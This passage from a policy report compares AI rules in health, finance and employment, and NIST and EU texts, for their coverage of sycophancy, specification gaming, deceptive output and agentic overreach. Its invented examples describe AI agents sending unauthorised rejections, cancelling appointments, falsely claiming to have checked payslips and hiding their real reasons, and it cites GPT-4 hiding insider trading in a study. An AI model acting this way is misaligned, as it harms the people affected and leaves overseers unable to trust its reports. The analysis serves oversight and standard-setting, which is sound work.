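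Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the duties for these uses have moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the regulation postponing them took effect on 27 July, six days before the original date. Even then, the duties will not cover some software in the sector, because not every AI system that an employer uses counts as high-risk.

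The Act names more risks than any of the US rules. Developers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, logging and human oversight. The oversight provision names automation bias. The same requirements apply to hiring and to other high-risk uses, such as education and policing. The employment entries describe what a tool does but not how a hiring tool in particular might fail.

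Developers must also test a system against measures that they define in advance and that suit its intended purpose. The keyword screener would pass if its developer chose agreement with past recruiters as the measure, but fail if the developer chose performance at work. Like the hospital guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI, the Act therefore covers specification gaming only if someone picks the right outcome.

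The logging and oversight duties give some protection against agentic overreach. Suppose an employer tells an agent to rank 300 applicants, and the agent also emails rejections to the lowest 200. The emails should appear in the logs, and the person overseeing the agent must be able to stop it, but they could not take back emails already sent.

### The psychologists' standard

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the US professional body for psychologists who study work, published voluntary recommendations on AI-based hiring assessments in January 2023. SIOP recommends that an assessment's scores predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent when a candidate takes the assessment again, and treat groups fairly. It also recommends documenting how the developer built and scored the assessment. Apart from unfairness, the main risks are therefore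 poor prediction, unstable scores and decisions that nobody can check afterwards.

SIOP recommends evidence of validity for every assessment, whether or not there is a gap between groups. This makes its standard the most useful of the employment documents against specification gaming. An employer that followed it would compare the keyword screener's scores with job performance even though the ratio was 0.90, and would have a good chance of finding the problem. But an employer that ignores it faces no penalty from SIOP.

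Consistency is the closest the standard comes to covering sycophancy, but a retest has the same weakness as the repeated queries the FSB suggests, because a model that defers to the recruiter's opinion both times will look reliable.

### Codes for the employment documents

The codes for Colorado follow the duties that the law firms describe.

| Document and legal force | Sycophancy | Specification gaming | Deceptive output | Agentic overreach |
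|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines (1978), interpretive guidance that the EEOC plans to rescind | Absent: no test of how a user's opinion affects scores | Implied where there is adverse impact: the employer must justify the procedure | Absent: records concern selection rates | Absent: no limits on what a tool may do |
| New York City Local Law 144, binding | Absent: audits report only selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | Absent: the ratios do not measure ability to do the job | Absent: notices cover the use of a tool, not its statements | Absent: no limits on what a tool may do |
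| California regulations (2025), binding | Absent: testing concerns bias between groups | Implied where there is adverse impact: the tool must be job-related | Absent: records cover the employer's decisions and data | Absent: no limits on what a tool may do |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment, binding | Absent: covers discriminatory effects | Absent: no general check that a tool measures the job | Absent: notice covers the use of AI | Absent: no limits on what a tool may do |
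| Colorado SB 26-189, binding from January 2027 | Absent: the nearest duty is "human review" | Absent: review of a single decision can miss the pattern | Absent: notice and record duties fall on the company | Implied: "human review" could reveal a rejection that nobody authorised |
| EU AI Act, binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Absent: names only automation bias | Implied: testing must suit the intended purpose | Implied: people can ask for an explanation of AI's role in some decisions | Implied: logs and the power to stop the system |
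| SIOP recommendations (2023), voluntary | Absent: the nearest requirement is consistent scores | Implied: scores must predict job performance | Absent: documentation covers how the developer built the tool | Absent: covers assessments, not agents |

The EU code for deceptive output is generous, because the safeguard depends on a rejected applicant asking what part AI played. The employer then has to find out, and the log may contradict an assistant's claim that a recruiter had read the application. But an applicant who believes that claim has little reason to ask. The Colorado code for agentic overreach has a similar limit, because the safeguard depends on someone reviewing the rejection.

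## Do the broader risk categories already cover the unnamed failures?

Broad risk categories already cover some of the failures that sector standards don't name, mainly specification gaming and agentic overreach. They cover sycophancy and deceptive outputs much less well, because a system that flatters or deceives users can still pass an ordinary accuracy test or human review.

### The three sectors together

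| Sector | Document | Sycophancy | Specification gaming | Deceptive output | Agentic overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Health | CHAI tests for agents | Excluded for basic chatbots; absent for agents | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Health | CHAI tests for wellness apps | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent |
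| Health | HSCC glossary | Absent | Named | Absent | Named |
| Finance | US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | Excluded | Excluded for generative and agentic AI; implied for other AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Finance | FSB consultation report | Absent | Named | Implied | Named |
| Employment | Uniform Guidelines | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Employment | New York City Local Law 144 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
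| Employment | California regulations | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Employment | Illinois amendment | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Employment | Colorado SB 26-189 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| Employment | EU AI Act | Absent | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Employment | SIOP recommendations | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent |

None of the 13 documents names sycophancy or deceptive output. Three name agentic overreach, and two of those also name specification gaming, but all three date from 2026 and none is binding. The five binding laws and regulations, all on employment, name none of the four failures.

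The employment documents deal mostly with discrimination, so including them raises the "absent" totals. The pattern remains without them. All six health and finance documents name or imply specification gaming for at least some systems, but only one implies sycophancy, and only in conversations about suicide risk.

The standards' coverage doesn't match the strength of the evidence either. Drafters name agentic overreach most often, although it has the weakest evidence from these sectors, and they never name sycophancy, which has the strongest.

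### What the MIT mapping found

Thirteen documents is a small sample. The MIT AI Risk Initiative analyses a much larger one with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, piloted this analysis on more than 950 laws, regulations and other documents from CSET's archive. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that an update in April 2026 raised the number to over 1,000.

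A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores each document's coverage of 24 risks and 14 economic sectors. A risk scores 1 if the document never mentions it and 2 if the document mentions it briefly without specific measures. A score of 3 requires clear governance measures, usually in a paragraph or more. The researchers chose this model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents.

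The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists security weaknesses, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency as the most covered risks. The least covered are AI welfare, risks from interacting agents, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm. The initiative suggests that coverage may partly depend on how directly a risk fits an established regulatory concept.

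Neither list includes misaligned goals, but *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for them. The paper analyses the archive's 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including proposals that never became law.

| Risk | Documents that mention it, of 684 | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
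| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Risks from interacting agents | 9 | 1 |

Fewer than 6 per cent of the documents mention misaligned goals, and 1.5 per cent cover them in detail. MIT's definition of this risk includes reward hacking and systems that use deception to reach their goals, so it covers parts of two of the four failures. Sycophancy has no category of its own. A passage about it could be counted under misaligned goals, false information or overreliance, and nobody could identify it from the totals.

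None of the 13 sector documents can be among these 684, because each is either non-federal or falls outside the date range. The federal figures are therefore separate evidence that misalignment rarely appears in AI rules.

Health care appears in 170 of the federal documents, and 67 of them cover it in detail. Finance appears in only 93, and 36 of them cover it in detail, even though a panel of 272 experts gave it the highest vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks. Hung and colleagues note that general laws already regulate both sectors heavily, and the archive mostly leaves such laws out. Employment isn't one of the 14 sectors. Personnel services fall under administrative and support services, which 36 documents mention and none covers in detail. Those counts are a poor measure of hiring rules because employers in every sector hire people.

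### How far to trust the coding

Six documents are a small sample for checking how well a model recognises a rare risk. If 6 per cent of documents mention misaligned goals, a random sample of six has about a 70 per cent chance of including none of them. The comparison with human reviewers may therefore have barely tested this category.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that the model tends to overstate coverage in documents that use governance language, so 38 would be an overcount, if anything. The problem was worst for governance failure, and in its *AI Governance Map* the Initiative tells readers not to rely on that result. A systematic validation study is still under way. The counts also give a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order.

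*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, seems to reach the opposite result. Alignment and control had the highest average score of its eight risk categories. But the analysis scored prominent AI policies such as the EU AI Act, not hundreds of ordinary federal documents, and the average was only 1.04 on a scale where 2 means a policy addresses a risk substantively and 3 means it makes some attempt at enforceable provisions. The analysis also found that no current policy clearly covers monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

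### The case for broad categories

It would matter little that standards name few failures if their broad categories covered the rest, and there are good reasons to write standards that way. The 1978 federal selection guidelines can apply to a résumé screener that nobody had imagined then, because they require a procedure to measure what the job involves, whatever technology it uses. If they had only listed the faults of 1970s aptitude tests, they would be useless now.

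Long lists also become outdated quickly. Hung and colleagues found that several federal measures took over a year to go from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. By contrast, GPT-5.1 was released fewer than 100 days after GPT-5. They add that very specific rules may promote the wrong remedy. A law requiring models to pass one sycophancy benchmark, for example, would encourage developers to train for that benchmark, which could lead to specification gaming.

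Broad categories are also easier for organisations to use. A nurse can report a dangerous recommendation without having heard of sycophancy. Palmieri and colleagues, who otherwise criticise the hospital guidance, observe that its monitoring and incident reporting resemble programmes hospitals already run. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to use those structures where possible "rather than creating something new".

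The argument about speed is weaker for guidance than for statutes. CHAI published its playbooks eight months after the hospital guidance, and it could revise them just as quickly. Naming a risk won't necessarily make guidance go out of date, either. Several standards already name automation bias, which concerns how people treat machines and doesn't depend on any one technology. A sentence about answers that shift towards the user's opinion would probably stay relevant for as long.

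Documents can also name a broad risk without saying much about it. Hung and colleagues found that no risk received detailed coverage in more than half of the documents that mentioned it. They accept that some documents may be deliberately brief to allow flexibility, but warn that naming a risk without criteria for assessing it can leave people unsure what compliance means. Whether the broader categories cover the unnamed failures therefore depends on what the usual controls would detect in practice. The examples that follow use invented figures.

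### Accuracy tests and sycophancy

A diagnostic assistant answers 95 per cent of neutral questions correctly, but only 60 per cent when the user states a wrong belief. If that happens in 30 per cent of real cases, its accuracy in use is:

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% = 84.5%

Over 10,000 cases, the assistant gives 1,550 wrong answers instead of the 500 that the hospital expects. Validation on neutral questions never reveals the extra errors, because it gives 95 per cent accuracy every time.

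The loss may be smaller in practice. With a drop of about 12 percentage points, as the two commercial models showed in the simulated consultations, accuracy in use would be 91.4 per cent. A hospital can't work out its own figure without knowing how often its users state wrong beliefs, and few hospitals are likely to have counted.

Monitoring after deployment has a better chance of finding the problem, provided the hospital compares the answers with what later happened to patients. Even then, staff might blame the lower score on harder cases or changing data. The guidance calls for comparing outputs with a known parameter, and a busy hospital could easily use the doctor's own diagnosis as that parameter.

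That choice would lead the hospital to keep a sycophantic model and reject a better one. Suppose the doctor is wrong in 30 per cent of cases. A model that always adopts the doctor's wrong belief, and is right in 95 per cent of the other cases, would be correct in only 66.5 per cent of all cases but would match the doctor in 96.5 per cent. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time, whatever the doctor believed, would match the doctor in at most 68 per cent.

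Testers can easily find the problem by asking each question with and without the wrong belief, as in the earlier bond example. A gap of 35 points would be obvious after a hundred questions. The accuracy category allows for this test, but the word "accuracy" wouldn't lead anyone to think of it.

### Bias audits

An audit that compares accuracy between groups might detect sycophancy by accident. If older patients state a wrong belief in 40 per cent of their conversations with the assistant and younger patients in 20 per cent, the assistant's accuracy is 81 per cent for the older group and 88 per cent for the younger. An auditor using real conversations would see the seven-point gap, but would probably suspect a shortage of older patients in the training data, and adding more data from them wouldn't help.

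If both groups were wrong equally often, there would be no gap. There would also be none on neutral test questions, because the assistant scores 95 per cent for everyone. Hiring audits miss specification gaming in the same way, as happened with the keyword screener, which had an acceptable ratio.

### Outcome checks and specification gaming

Broad categories cover specification gaming best, because psychologists and bank validators were checking whether scores serve their purpose long before generative AI. NIST's *Map*, part of the playbook for its voluntary framework, warns that "highly accurate and optimized systems can cause harm". A manager who has never heard of specification gaming can still ask whether a shorter average wait means patients saw a doctor sooner.

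Monitoring tends to be designed to catch declines in performance, though. The Joint Commission and CHAI give "major performance degradation after an update" as an example of an event to report, but a system that starts gaming its measure appears to improve. If a bank's agent resolves 60 fraud alerts a day for months and then 240 a day after an update, an alarm set for low output won't go off. The bank would need to investigate sudden improvements too, and a standard that named specification gaming would give its staff a reason to do so.

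### Human review and deceptive outputs

Human oversight can mean very different things. Suppose a bank's agent processes 1,000 loan applications and reports that it checked the applicant's payslips every time, but in 100 cases it never opened them. A reviewer who relies on the agent's explanations reads 1,000 plausible accounts and can't tell which are false. This review could still catch an explanation that contradicts the application form or recommends a loan the bank doesn't offer.

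A reviewer who compared the explanations for 50 randomly chosen applications with the log of opened files would expect to find five false reports, and the chance of finding none is below 1 per cent. This check takes far less reading than the other reviewer's and works much better, but either reviewer would satisfy a rule that requires only "human review".

Logs are less useful when the agent lies about its reasons. A bank's agent might reject an applicant because of their postcode but blame their income. If it opened both records, the logs wouldn't show which one it relied on. The bank could change the postcode and run the application again. A different decision would show that the explanation was incomplete or wrong, but not whether the agent knew its real reason, so the bank still couldn't tell deception from error.

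### Permission limits and agentic overreach

Access controls work better because they can stop an action before it does harm. A clinic uses an agent to book appointments, and in one month the agent takes 40 unauthorised actions. In 25 it opens billing records, and in 15 it cancels existing appointments to make room for new ones. Blocking the agent's access to billing would have prevented the 25 billing actions, even if nobody had predicted them.

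The 15 cancellations are harder to prevent, because the agent needs the power to cancel when a patient asks. The command is the same whether or not a patient asked, so a permission system can't block only the unrequested cancellations. The clinic could require staff to approve each cancellation, which takes time, or cap the number per day, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

The hospital guidance arguably deserves a better code here, because it includes access controls and applies the "minimum necessary" standard from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A hospital that treated its agent like a new employee would sensibly limit what the agent could read. But these controls concern data, so they wouldn't stop the agent from canceling appointments.

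### Where a missing name matters most

Naming a failure is most useful when the usual control misses it but an easy test would find it. Sycophancy fits that description best. Asking each question twice takes little more work than the validation many organisations already do, but staff are unlikely to think of it unless someone suggests it.

The missing name matters nearly as much for deceptive outputs. A name would give reviewers a reason to check explanations against records, though it wouldn't solve the problem of false reasons. A name matters less for specification gaming, because an independent outcome measure can expose it whatever it is called. It probably matters least for agentic overreach, because security teams already restrict access routinely and the newer guidance on agents names the failure.

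If a standard names specific failures, staff may treat the short list as complete and stop looking for others. Drafters can reduce that risk by keeping the broad duty and adding the named failures as examples. CHAI already gives examples with the baseline controls in its playbooks, so it could put the paired questions under risk assessment without adding a new category.

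## How have cross-sector AI rules dealt with misalignment?

Cross-sector AI rules have dealt with misalignment inconsistently. In April 2024, NIST listed misalignment and deceptive behaviour by AI systems in the draft of its voluntary Generative AI Profile, but neither appeared in the profile's final risk definitions three months later. Drafts of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI told developers to check for loss of human oversight, an extreme result of misalignment. But the Code is for companies that build models, and hospitals, banks and employers mostly just use them.

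### What NIST removed

The profile, also called NIST AI 600-1, defines twelve risks that generative AI (GAI) creates or makes worse. One of them, Human-AI Configuration, concerns how people and AI systems work together. The draft definition in the table comes from Sheppard Mullin's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024), and the final one comes from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024).

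| Subject | Draft, April 2024 | Final text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of AI | "algorithmic aversion" | "algorithmic aversion" |
| Too much trust in AI | "automation bias or over-reliance" | "automation bias, over-reliance" |
| Treating AI as human | "anthropomorphization" | "inappropriately anthropomorphizing GAI systems" |
| Attachment to AI | "emotional entanglement between humans and GAI systems" | "emotional entanglement with GAI systems" |
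| Wrong goals | "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes" | Removed |
| Deception by AI | "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" | Removed |
| Misuse by people | "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans" | Not in the definition, but in a general passage on where risks come from |

NIST removed the definition's two items on how the AI system itself behaves and kept only the parts that describe a person's reaction to AI.

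The draft attributed deceptive behaviour to "programming or anticipated human validation". The second cause, expecting a person's approval, is close to sycophancy, so under the four codes the draft named deceptive outputs and implied sycophancy. It also implied specification gaming, because systems game badly specified goals. The final definition covers none of these.

NIST still partly covers deception under another risk, confabulation. Its final definition adds that false content may leave users "misled or deceived", and NIST warns that a model could falsely claim to be human or give invented reasons for an answer. But NIST explains confabulation as a natural result of predicting the next word. That explanation fits hallucination better than it fits the hiring assistant described earlier, which contradicted its own log.

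Suppose a hospital copies the twelve risks into its risk register and assigns each to a manager. Under the final text, the manager responsible for Human-AI Configuration would probably train staff not to trust the software too much. Under the draft, the same manager would also have had to ask the vendor whether the software misleads staff, a problem that training can't solve.

The profile is voluntary, but other rules build on NIST's work. For example, the Treasury-backed finance framework adapts NIST's structure. Sheppard Mullin describes proposed state legislation that would give companies a legal defence if they followed a recognised risk framework, and NIST's framework is among the most cited in the United States. A company relying on that defence would have good reason to work through NIST's list, but less reason to go beyond it.

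### How NIST wrote the profile

NIST set up a public working group on generative AI in June 2023, according to a timeline from NIST (2024). In October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the agency to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework. NIST requested information in December and released the draft on 29 April 2024. A Federal Register notice (NIST, 2024) gave the public until 2 June to comment on it and three other drafts. NIST's review board approved the final text on 25 July.

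Anyone could join the working group, but NIST limited it to four subjects: governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents. NIST acknowledges that the profile's suggested actions mainly address these four. Testing before deployment could include tests for misalignment, but nobody was assigned to work out what to do about misalignment itself. Even if the words had stayed in the definition, the profile might have suggested few actions to go with them.

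NIST lists 82 submissions on the draft, including two from the same person. Sorting them by name gives these approximate totals:

| Type of submitter | Submissions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, telecoms and consulting firms, and their trade bodies | 31 | Microsoft, OpenAI, TechNet |
| Individuals, including one anonymous | 13 | |
| Companies and associations from other sectors | 9 | American Bankers Association, Kaiser Permanente |
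| Alignment and AI safety organisations | 9 | Apollo Research, METR |
| Civil society groups | 7 | Data & Society, Queer in AI |
| Universities | 6 | Stanford, Johns Hopkins |
| Others, including public bodies and a standards committee | 7 | Tennessee's attorney general with 13 states |

Technology companies and their trade bodies sent more than three times as many submissions as the alignment organisations. But the alignment organisations' nine submissions were a lot for a small research field, and they gave NIST plenty of advice on misalignment before it wrote the final text.

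Few submissions came from the three sectors. In health care, Kaiser Permanente and the imaging division of AdvaMed, a trade body for medical device makers, sent submissions. In finance, the American Bankers Association and the Society of Actuaries did. The closest to an employment submission came from Magnit, a company that manages contract workers for other firms.

### Requests to say more about misalignment

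The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe, made the most direct request. Its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) asked NIST to separate misalignment from Human-AI Configuration and make it its own risk category. MIRI argued that misalignment needs different measurements and remedies from the rest of Human-AI Configuration, and that it can arise without any human interaction. MIRI gave sycophancy as its example of misalignment in existing systems.

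MIRI proposed splitting the Human-AI Configuration category in two. A separate Misalignment category would include badly specified goals, deception, manipulation and power-seeking. Human-AI Configuration would keep algorithm aversion, automation bias or over-reliance, "inappropriate anthropomorphism" and emotional entanglement.

That second list is almost exactly what NIST published in July. NIST even added the word "inappropriately" to the draft's "anthropomorphizing". But it didn't create the other category, so the items MIRI wanted to move there were left out. This doesn't show that NIST was following MIRI's letter, because the draft already contained all the surviving items, and anyone who removed the items about the AI's own behaviour would have ended up with much the same list.

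Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, raised a similar objection in *Comments on NIST’s Draft Profile on Generative AI*. They said that Human-AI Configuration combined problems with different harms and remedies, such as people's aversion to automation and models' capacity to deceive. A bank might reduce aversion with a training session, but it would need to test the model to find deception. They suggested adding six risks, including persuasion and deception, accidents caused by unintended behaviour, and loss of control.

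At least one technology company, Hugging Face (2024), which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models, also listed "deceptive capabilities" among the worrying risks in the category. It recommended that developers state what a model is for, and that outputs outside that purpose be treated as flaws and reported publicly. If applied to agents, this principle would cover much of their overreach.

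The Center for AI Policy's *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI* objected that the draft's twelve risks omitted the most serious danger, that AI systems could permanently escape human control. This failure is much more extreme than an assistant flattering a doctor, and NIST could reasonably have excluded loss of control while still naming flattery.

MIRI's proposals have the same difficulty. Most of its suggested actions, such as requiring an affirmative case that further development is safe, were for powerful systems that could harm society as a whole. A hospital buying a note-taking tool could make little use of such a requirement. MIRI's suggestion to monitor for subtle manipulation, including which facts a system emphasises, would have been more useful and might have exposed the missing bleed in the earlier migraine example.

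### Requests from industry and civil society

Industry's letters dealt more with workload, legal exposure and structure. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, wanted NIST to place eleven of its twelve risks under the main framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, fairness and reliability. It wanted NIST to deal with the twelfth, environmental impact, separately. SIIA (2024) argued that NIST would then not need to keep revising a list of risks as research and law developed.

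SIIA made seven recommendations on the profile and did not ask NIST to delete misalignment in any of them. But its plan would probably have made the subject harder to find, because it placed Human-AI Configuration under explainability and fairness. The scheduling agent that closed old referrals could be perfectly explainable, treat every group alike, and still be misaligned.

Civil society groups did not necessarily want a longer list either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) recommended treating generative AI risks as extensions of the general AI risks in NIST's framework. SIIA wanted something similar, but EPIC also wanted NIST to use its own typologies of harm.

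SIIA also objected that NIST had marked more than 315 actions as "foundational", meaning that organisations should treat them as a minimum. Murray and colleagues made much the same complaint. Being told by both a trade body and a safety research group that its document was too long to use gave NIST a strong reason to shorten it, though both complaints were about the actions rather than the definitions.

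BSA, another software trade body, mainly asked for changes on other subjects. It wanted NIST to allow the full legal use of data for training and to revise its recommendations on audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and impact assessments (BSA, 2024). M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, asked for more on organisational, human and national security risks.

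Public Knowledge, a US group that campaigns on technology and copyright, concentrated on intellectual property and content provenance. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2024) argued that companies already have strong financial reasons to deal with copyright, because the law sets damages they can calculate. The harm from biased outputs, or from users relying on false ones, is much harder to calculate and often falls on others. Companies may therefore put too much effort into copyright and too little into these other problems.

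This argument applies at least as well to sycophancy. A bank's lawyers, who can estimate the cost of a copyright claim, would struggle to do the same for an assistant that agrees with customers too readily. If Garcia is right, a voluntary list is most useful when it includes risks that companies have little financial reason to look for.

None of these requests was for NIST to delete or narrow the wording on misalignment and deception. But they come from only a small share of the 82 submissions, so another company or trade body may have asked for that.

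### NIST's rule on evidence

In the final text, NIST focuses on risks that had an "existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing and leaves out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". It says it will consider more risks as evidence accumulates.

NIST states this rule for the profile as a whole and does not connect it to the change in Human-AI Configuration, so the rule is not documented evidence of why NIST removed the words.

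The rule could explain why the more extreme forms of misalignment were removed. MIRI conceded that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger, and that some of the risks "may seem speculative". A cautious official could have read that as a reason to leave the category out. But MIRI had anticipated this and advised organisations not to assume a risk is small because it is hard to measure.

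The rule explains the removal of deception less well, because the submissions pointed NIST to experiments. MIRI linked to published research on sycophancy, and the reading list on deception from Murray and colleagues included the study by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 hid its insider trading in a simulated stock market. An official could object that the simulation is too far from real use. NIST gives particular weight to risks that researchers have demonstrated "in similar contexts", and in 2024 there was much less evidence from medical or financial tasks than there is now.

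But NIST doesn't seem to have applied that standard strictly. The first risk on its list is that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST says this may happen "in the future", cites research finding that language models offered minimal help beyond a search engine, and accepts that existing tools cannot do some of what it describes. Perhaps NIST thought it was enough that researchers had studied the question, but they had studied deception as well, so it should also have qualified.

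NIST may instead have been uneasy about describing software as if it had intentions. NIST reports in a footnote that some commenters disliked the words "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they make AI sound human. For a similar reason, Garcia wanted to replace "plagiarized" with "copyright infringing" in one of the suggested actions. The phrase "deceptive behaviors by AI systems" is open to the same objection.

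NIST was more willing to attribute deception to people than to AI systems. On 26 July 2024, the day after it approved the profile, it released draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which describes AI helping bad actors to act "in a deceptive and obfuscated manner". NIST had just removed nearly the same adjectives from its description of AI systems.

If the objection was to the vocabulary, NIST could have changed the wording and kept the subject. For example, it could have described deceptive outputs as "statements that contradict information available to the system", which doesn't attribute an intention to anyone.

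### NIST's later work on agents

NIST does not appear to have restored the wording. An anonymous reference page, *NIST AI 600-1*, reports that the profile has not changed since July 2024 and that NIST has not scheduled a companion profile for agents. The page is unofficial and covers events only up to about March 2026, so it is weak evidence about the months since then.

NIST has begun to collect advice on AI agents, mainly as a security matter. Several companies that responded to its request for information on securing agents argued that a model's own refusals are not an adequate safeguard. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports that Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others want at least one fixed control outside the model. One filing cites attacks that got past the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

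Fixed controls would help against overreach even when there is no attacker. If a bank asks an agent to list dormant accounts, separate software could block any command to close one, even if the agent judged the closure sensible. Many of the filings also call for each agent to have its own verifiable identity, limited authority and credentials that a company can cancel within moments. The telecoms company Ericsson compares agents to "new insiders", which describes agentic overreach well because an insider already has valid access.

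The same approach does little against the other failures. A sycophantic assistant needs no special access to agree with a doctor, and a screener can reward copied keywords while staying within its permissions.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote in its submission about a different problem, the threats that agents could pose when working inside AI companies, especially on AI research. Those threats matter a great deal for developers, but a bank or hospital can't do anything about them.

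NIST has also drafted guidance on automated tests of language models. EPIC and 17 other civil society organisations asked NIST to encourage tests for particular fields, including housing and lending (EPIC, 2026). Their concern was civil rights, but tests built for lending could also include the loan officer's opinion, which a general test is unlikely to do.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people can use for many different tasks. In December 2023, negotiators agreed to leave much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. The fullest account of how the Code took shape is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl. It draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. Its findings concern the first three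 drafts because it was published before the Code was final.

The second draft of the Code divided risks into two groups. Developers following the Code would have to identify and reduce "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and a loss of human oversight. They could choose whether to address additional risks, including those to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment.

The draft therefore put a risk closely related to misalignment in the stronger group, which is nearly the reverse of what NIST's profile did. But the four failures usually cause something far smaller than a loss of oversight of an AI system. A model could agree with thousands of patients about their wrong diagnoses even while its developer can still switch it off. A developer might well test for sabotage and hidden goals without ever testing for sycophancy.

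By contrast, the third draft made "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk, as Google and Microsoft had urged in identical wording. Developers would need to consider it only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. For comparison, US hiring rules name almost no risk except discrimination.

### The complaint about industry access

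More than 1,000 parties expressed interest in helping write the Code, and the EU's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Model developers also got their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the other 350 or so organisations had no access to these workshops and did not receive the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

In the ordinary meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the top ten, though sources claimed it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, only react with emojis. Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

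Google, by contrast, complained to the European Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the developers. In numbers alone, that was true. The 15 US companies on the reported list for the developer workshops made up nearly half of those invited, so developers were probably fewer than one in ten of the approved organisations. But developers could question the drafters directly, so they didn't need many votes in an app to have influence.

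Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society, but the Commission included it anyway while giving developers direct access.

The two groups also questioned the independence of the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers, and the Centre for European Policy Studies counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not illegal and do not automatically create a conflict of interest, but may be a political problem.

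The Commission and the AI Office had not replied when the investigation was published. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two consultancies did not respond.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and several of its sources are anonymous, but the identical wording in the two companies' papers is strong evidence that they coordinated. The order of events also suggests that the lobbying worked, though the drafters may have had other reasons for moving discrimination.

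The investigation is less helpful on misalignment because it describes heavy lobbying on copyright and discrimination but none aimed specifically at loss of human oversight. One representative of an AI governance nonprofit had seen the industry resist outside evaluation and measures to reduce risk, but called this "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Better access for industry clearly can weaken a document, but the changes the investigators could trace here concerned risks that regulators already knew well.

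### What reaches hospitals, banks and employers

The Code is for model developers, who can refuse to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. A hospital that uses a model has no duties under the Code, so it benefits mainly if the developer improves the model or shares its test results.

There is often another company between a model's developer and the organization that uses it. For example, an employer may buy a hiring tool from a vendor that built it on a developer's model. Civil society groups objected that the third draft moved responsibility for assessing some risks entirely onto these intermediate companies. Corporate Europe Observatory calls this shift a long-standing aim of the large developers. The vendor knows how employers use its tool but has limited knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

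NIST had trouble with the same division of work. SIIA complained that NIST's draft profile mostly failed to separate developers' duties from their customers'. For example, a company that only uses a model can't document its training data, and the model's developer can't easily monitor what happens in each workplace.

Even complete test results from the developer would not show how a model behaves in a particular customer's setup. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives in to users' wrong beliefs in 3 per cent of general conversations. A hospital then configures the assistant so that every prompt begins with the doctor's suspected diagnosis. The rate there could be far higher, and only the hospital can measure it. Yet the NIST definition that its managers are most likely to consult covers staff trusting the assistant too much and leaves out the assistant deferring to staff.

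## Who convenes the standards, and who takes part?

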